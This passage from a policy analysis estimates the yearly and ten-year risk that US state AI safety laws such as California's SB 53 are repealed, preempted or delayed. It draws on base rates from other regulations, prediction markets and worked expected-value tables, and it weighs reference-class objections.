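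Agencies had a 67% higher risk of closure under a president from the opposing party. Applying that difference to the central estimate would give a reversal risk of about 2.7% a year while the party that passed the law stays in power and 4.5% a year after it loses power, or 13% and 21% over five years. Colorado's Democrats replaced their own AI law, so a law can be at risk even while the same party stays in power.

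**Preemption.** Congress can override state AI laws, a threat that federal and European laws do not face. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) examined how Congress had treated state rules on earlier technologies. They found that Congress seldom overrides state laws without replacing them with a federal rule, and that it usually overrides them with support from both parties. Preemption is most likely after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they are entrenched.

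In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect in 2016, Barack Obama signed a federal law that blocked it and set a far weaker standard. Vermont was the only state with such a requirement in force, but about half the states were considering one, and food companies feared that more states would adopt one.

Preemption doesn't always weaken regulation. When Congress overrode state food labeling laws around 1990, it set tough rules and let states enforce them. In 1967 it took over vehicle emissions standards but allowed California to keep stricter ones. By contrast, its 1978 airline law cut back federal regulation and also barred states from regulating fares and routes. Companies ended up with clearly lighter rules in two of the four examples that Fu and Phillips-Robins give. The examples were chosen to illustrate an argument,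 so one-half is not a base rate.

They also thought the case for federal regulation was strongest for AI model development, because it is a national industry and raises national security questions. If Congress follows this reasoning, the laws on catastrophic risk are more exposed to reversal than most state AI laws. Most of the 107 AI laws that states passed in 2024 dealt with narrow subjects such as sexual images or political advertising.

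Nobody has a reliable probability for federal preemption. The prediction market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* on Manifold put the chance at 24%, but only 13 people had taken part. Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?* stood at 50% with a single trader, so it is uninformative. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* considered the preemption effort most likely to fail, because a bill has to overcome a Senate filibuster and satisfy many competing groups.

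The size of the adjustment can still be illustrated. Suppose Congress has a 20% chance of preempting state safety laws within five years, and half of the possible federal laws would be much weaker. That adds a separate 10% risk to the 16% from other causes:

1 − (0.84 × 0.90) = 0.24, or 24%.

Preemption could therefore raise the five-year risk for a state law by half without taking it outside the range in the table.

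**Fast-changing technology.** Legislators may need to revise an AI law often, because a definition that fits today's models may soon cover too many systems or too few. Each revision gives opponents a chance to undo the law. But a frightening new capability can win support for a law, as Anthropic's Mythos may have done in 2026. The 3% yearly rate for facial recognition laws is close to the central estimate, so it gives no reason to change the estimate. The pace of change mainly makes the range less reliable.

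#### A forecast about California's law

In Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025), forecasters at one point gave a 72% chance that a court would block at least part of California's SB 53 by that date. The law was still operating as enacted in December 2026, so they seem to have been too pessimistic about its survival. One miss proves little, since events given a 72% chance should fail to happen 28% of the time. The question was also broader than repeal, because a ruling against one minor clause would have counted.

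Another California law requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. A district court refused xAI's request to block it, and the state has asked an appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Like SB 53, this law requires companies to publish information about their models, so the appeal may show how likely courts are to uphold disclosure requirements.

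### How much of a law's value survives?

A weakened law may still provide most of its benefits, so the chance of repeal is not enough to estimate how much value would be lost. That also requires assuming what share of the benefits would remain under each outcome. The shares below are invented for illustration. The probabilities come from the ten-year estimates, with the 10% for laws undone without abolition split into 6% replaced and 4% disabled.

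| Outcome after ten years | Probability | Share of benefit kept | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 43% | 100% | 43.0% |
| Weakened or postponed | 27% | 60% | 16.2% |
| Replaced by a weaker law | 6% | 40% | 2.4% |
| Disabled | 4% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Abolished | 20% | 0% | 0.0% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **62.0%** |

The expected yearly benefit of such a law would fall to about 62% of its original level by the end of the tenth year. The loss builds up gradually, so the average over the ten years is higher. Adding up the expected benefit at the end of each year gives about 7.7 years' worth of full benefit out of a possible ten. The total would be about 9.1 years with the lowest yearly risks in the ranges and about 6.0 with the highest.

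The law's expected value is only modestly sensitive to the exact risk of repeal. The central yearly risk of being undone is 3.5 times the lowest one, but using the central risks instead of the lowest reduces the law's expected value by only about 15%. Doubt that the law would do any good is a much bigger reason to lower its value.

#### If the benefit comes early

An AI safety law may matter most in its first few years. The models it was written for could soon be obsolete, or later laws could take over its job. Suppose that 80% of the benefit would come in the first three years and the other 20% over the next seven. The law would be expected to keep 90% of its early benefit and 72% of the rest:

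(0.8 × 90%) + (0.2 × 72%) = 86%.

That compares with 77% if the benefit is spread evenly and 65% if it all comes in the last three years. Repeal does less damage when a law's benefit comes early, because opponents usually need time to win.

Delay does much more damage when a law's benefits would come early. Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) describes a 16-month delay to the EU's rules on hiring systems. A delay of that length removes 13% of a benefit spread evenly over ten years, but 44% of one spread evenly over only the first three.

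Temporary preemption has a similar effect. If the three-year override in the House draft that Roll Call reported on covered a law's first three years, the law would lose 30% of an evenly spread benefit, but 80% of the benefit in the example above. For a law that is needed soon, being "weakened or postponed" can be nearly as bad as repeal, and the 60% in the table would then be much too high.

### Does a policy win last about five years?

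Analysts who estimate the value of campaigning for a policy often assume that a win is worth about five years of having the policy. Some assume less, such as four years in one estimate for ballot initiatives and 18 months in one for the regulation of US coal plants.

These figures would be far too low as average lifetimes for a law. For a law to last five years on average, it would need a 20% chance of being undone each year, more than double the top of the range for opposed AI laws. At 3.5% a year, it would last about 29 years on average.

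But most analysts use five years to mean something else. They assume that the policy would eventually have passed without the campaign, so the campaign only brought it forward. A win then stops counting either when opponents undo the law or when it would have passed anyway. Combining the two risks gives:

| Yearly chance that the law would have passed later | Average years gained |
|---|---|
| 0% | 29 |
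| 5% | 12 |
| 10% | 8 |
| 17% | 5 |

Five years is therefore about right if a state that failed to pass the law would have a 17% chance of passing it in each later year. Freitas-Groff's study of close state referendums suggests a much lower chance, since just under 40% of the policies that narrowly failed were in place a century later. But AI policy may move faster, as California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a weaker safety law a year later. For a law that other legislators are likely to pass soon, five years could be too long.

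British departments normally use a longer period, ten years, when they estimate a regulation's costs and benefits, according to RPC's *Appraisal Periods* (2020), guidance from the UK committee that checks official estimates of what regulations will cost. They use ten years even for a rule that expires sooner, because they assume the government will renew it. Governments don't always do so, and California didn't renew its ban on facial recognition in police body cameras.

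The ten-year period used in Britain is a convention, not an estimate from data on repeal. Departments use longer periods when benefits arrive late, such as 25 years for rules on unhealthy food and 100 years for asbestos controls. For a rise in the minimum wage, they counted effects for only about two years, because wages would have caught up by then without it. Campaign analysts use the same reasoning.

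The choice between five and ten years also matters less when the benefit comes early. If the benefit is spread evenly over ten years, assuming that the law lasts exactly five years counts half of it, well below the 77% in the worked example. If 80% of the benefit comes in the first three years, the same assumption counts 86%, almost exactly what the fuller calculation gives. A five-year assumption could therefore be about right for an urgent AI law, but because of how early the benefit comes rather than because of repeal.

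### Is there a fair comparison for AI?

One objection to all of these figures is that AI has no fair reference class, because no earlier technology changed this quickly or had some of its own makers warning that it could cause human extinction. A useful test from critics of forecasting from past cases is whether the new case differs from the past cases more than those cases differ from one another. If it does, the forecaster is only drawing an analogy and should claim less confidence.

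Advanced AI has little in common with wind farms or soft drinks, but AI safety laws resemble the laws in these cases as pieces of legislation. Like a renewable electricity standard, SB 53 is a state statute that puts duties on a few large companies, and opponents can attack it through the same legislatures, courts and Congress. The base rates measure how often such attacks succeed, but not how a disaster, or an AI model that does most office work, would change the politics.

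Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this difficulty extends beyond AI to every theory of probability informative enough to guide decisions. Part of his answer is that probabilities are always conditional. A law can have one chance of repeal given that it is a state law and another given that an industry opposes it, and both can be correct. He concedes that this doesn't settle which one to rely on.

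*Multitudinous outside views* makes a similar point. Forecasters are told to start from the rate of similar events, but people will disagree about which events count as similar. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) gives practical advice from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who credits it to Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford. They recommend using several reference classes. If these give similar estimates, the estimate is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster needs to think harder about why.

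The reversal rates in these cases range from 0.8% to 10% a year. Much of this variation arises because the lowest rates include laws that nobody attacked, while the highest come from laws with determined opponents. But even among opposed laws, the rate ranges from 2% for renewable electricity standards to 10% for carbon prices, which is a good reason to distrust any single number, including 3.5%.

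### Do selected cases make any rate meaningless?

Another objection is that people chose most of these cases because they were interesting, so any rate calculated from them only reflects that choice. This is a strong objection to rates based on the three major repeal drives or on the list of carbon prices that faced a repeal drive. It is much weaker for groups that were counted in full. The World Bank listed every carbon price it knew of, and the count of renewable electricity standards included every state that had one.

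Complete families also limit how far selection can distort the answer. The reversal rate is 10% for carbon prices with a known repeal drive, and finding more failed campaigns can only lower it. However many are missing, the rate for opposed schemes is very unlikely to be below the 0.8% for all schemes, unless opponents systematically attack the safest ones. The true rate for opposed carbon prices is therefore probably between 0.8% and 10%.

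Even this wide range implies that organized opposition undoes some laws but usually doesn't do so quickly. At 0.8% a year, about 8% of opposed laws would be undone within ten years. At 10% a year, about 81% would last at least two years.

Bias in which families of laws were studied is itself harder to correct. If researchers did not study families with no repeals, even a reversal rate of 1% a year could be too high for the average regulation. This bias would matter less for AI safety laws, because their opponents have already taken their case to Congress, the White House and the courts.
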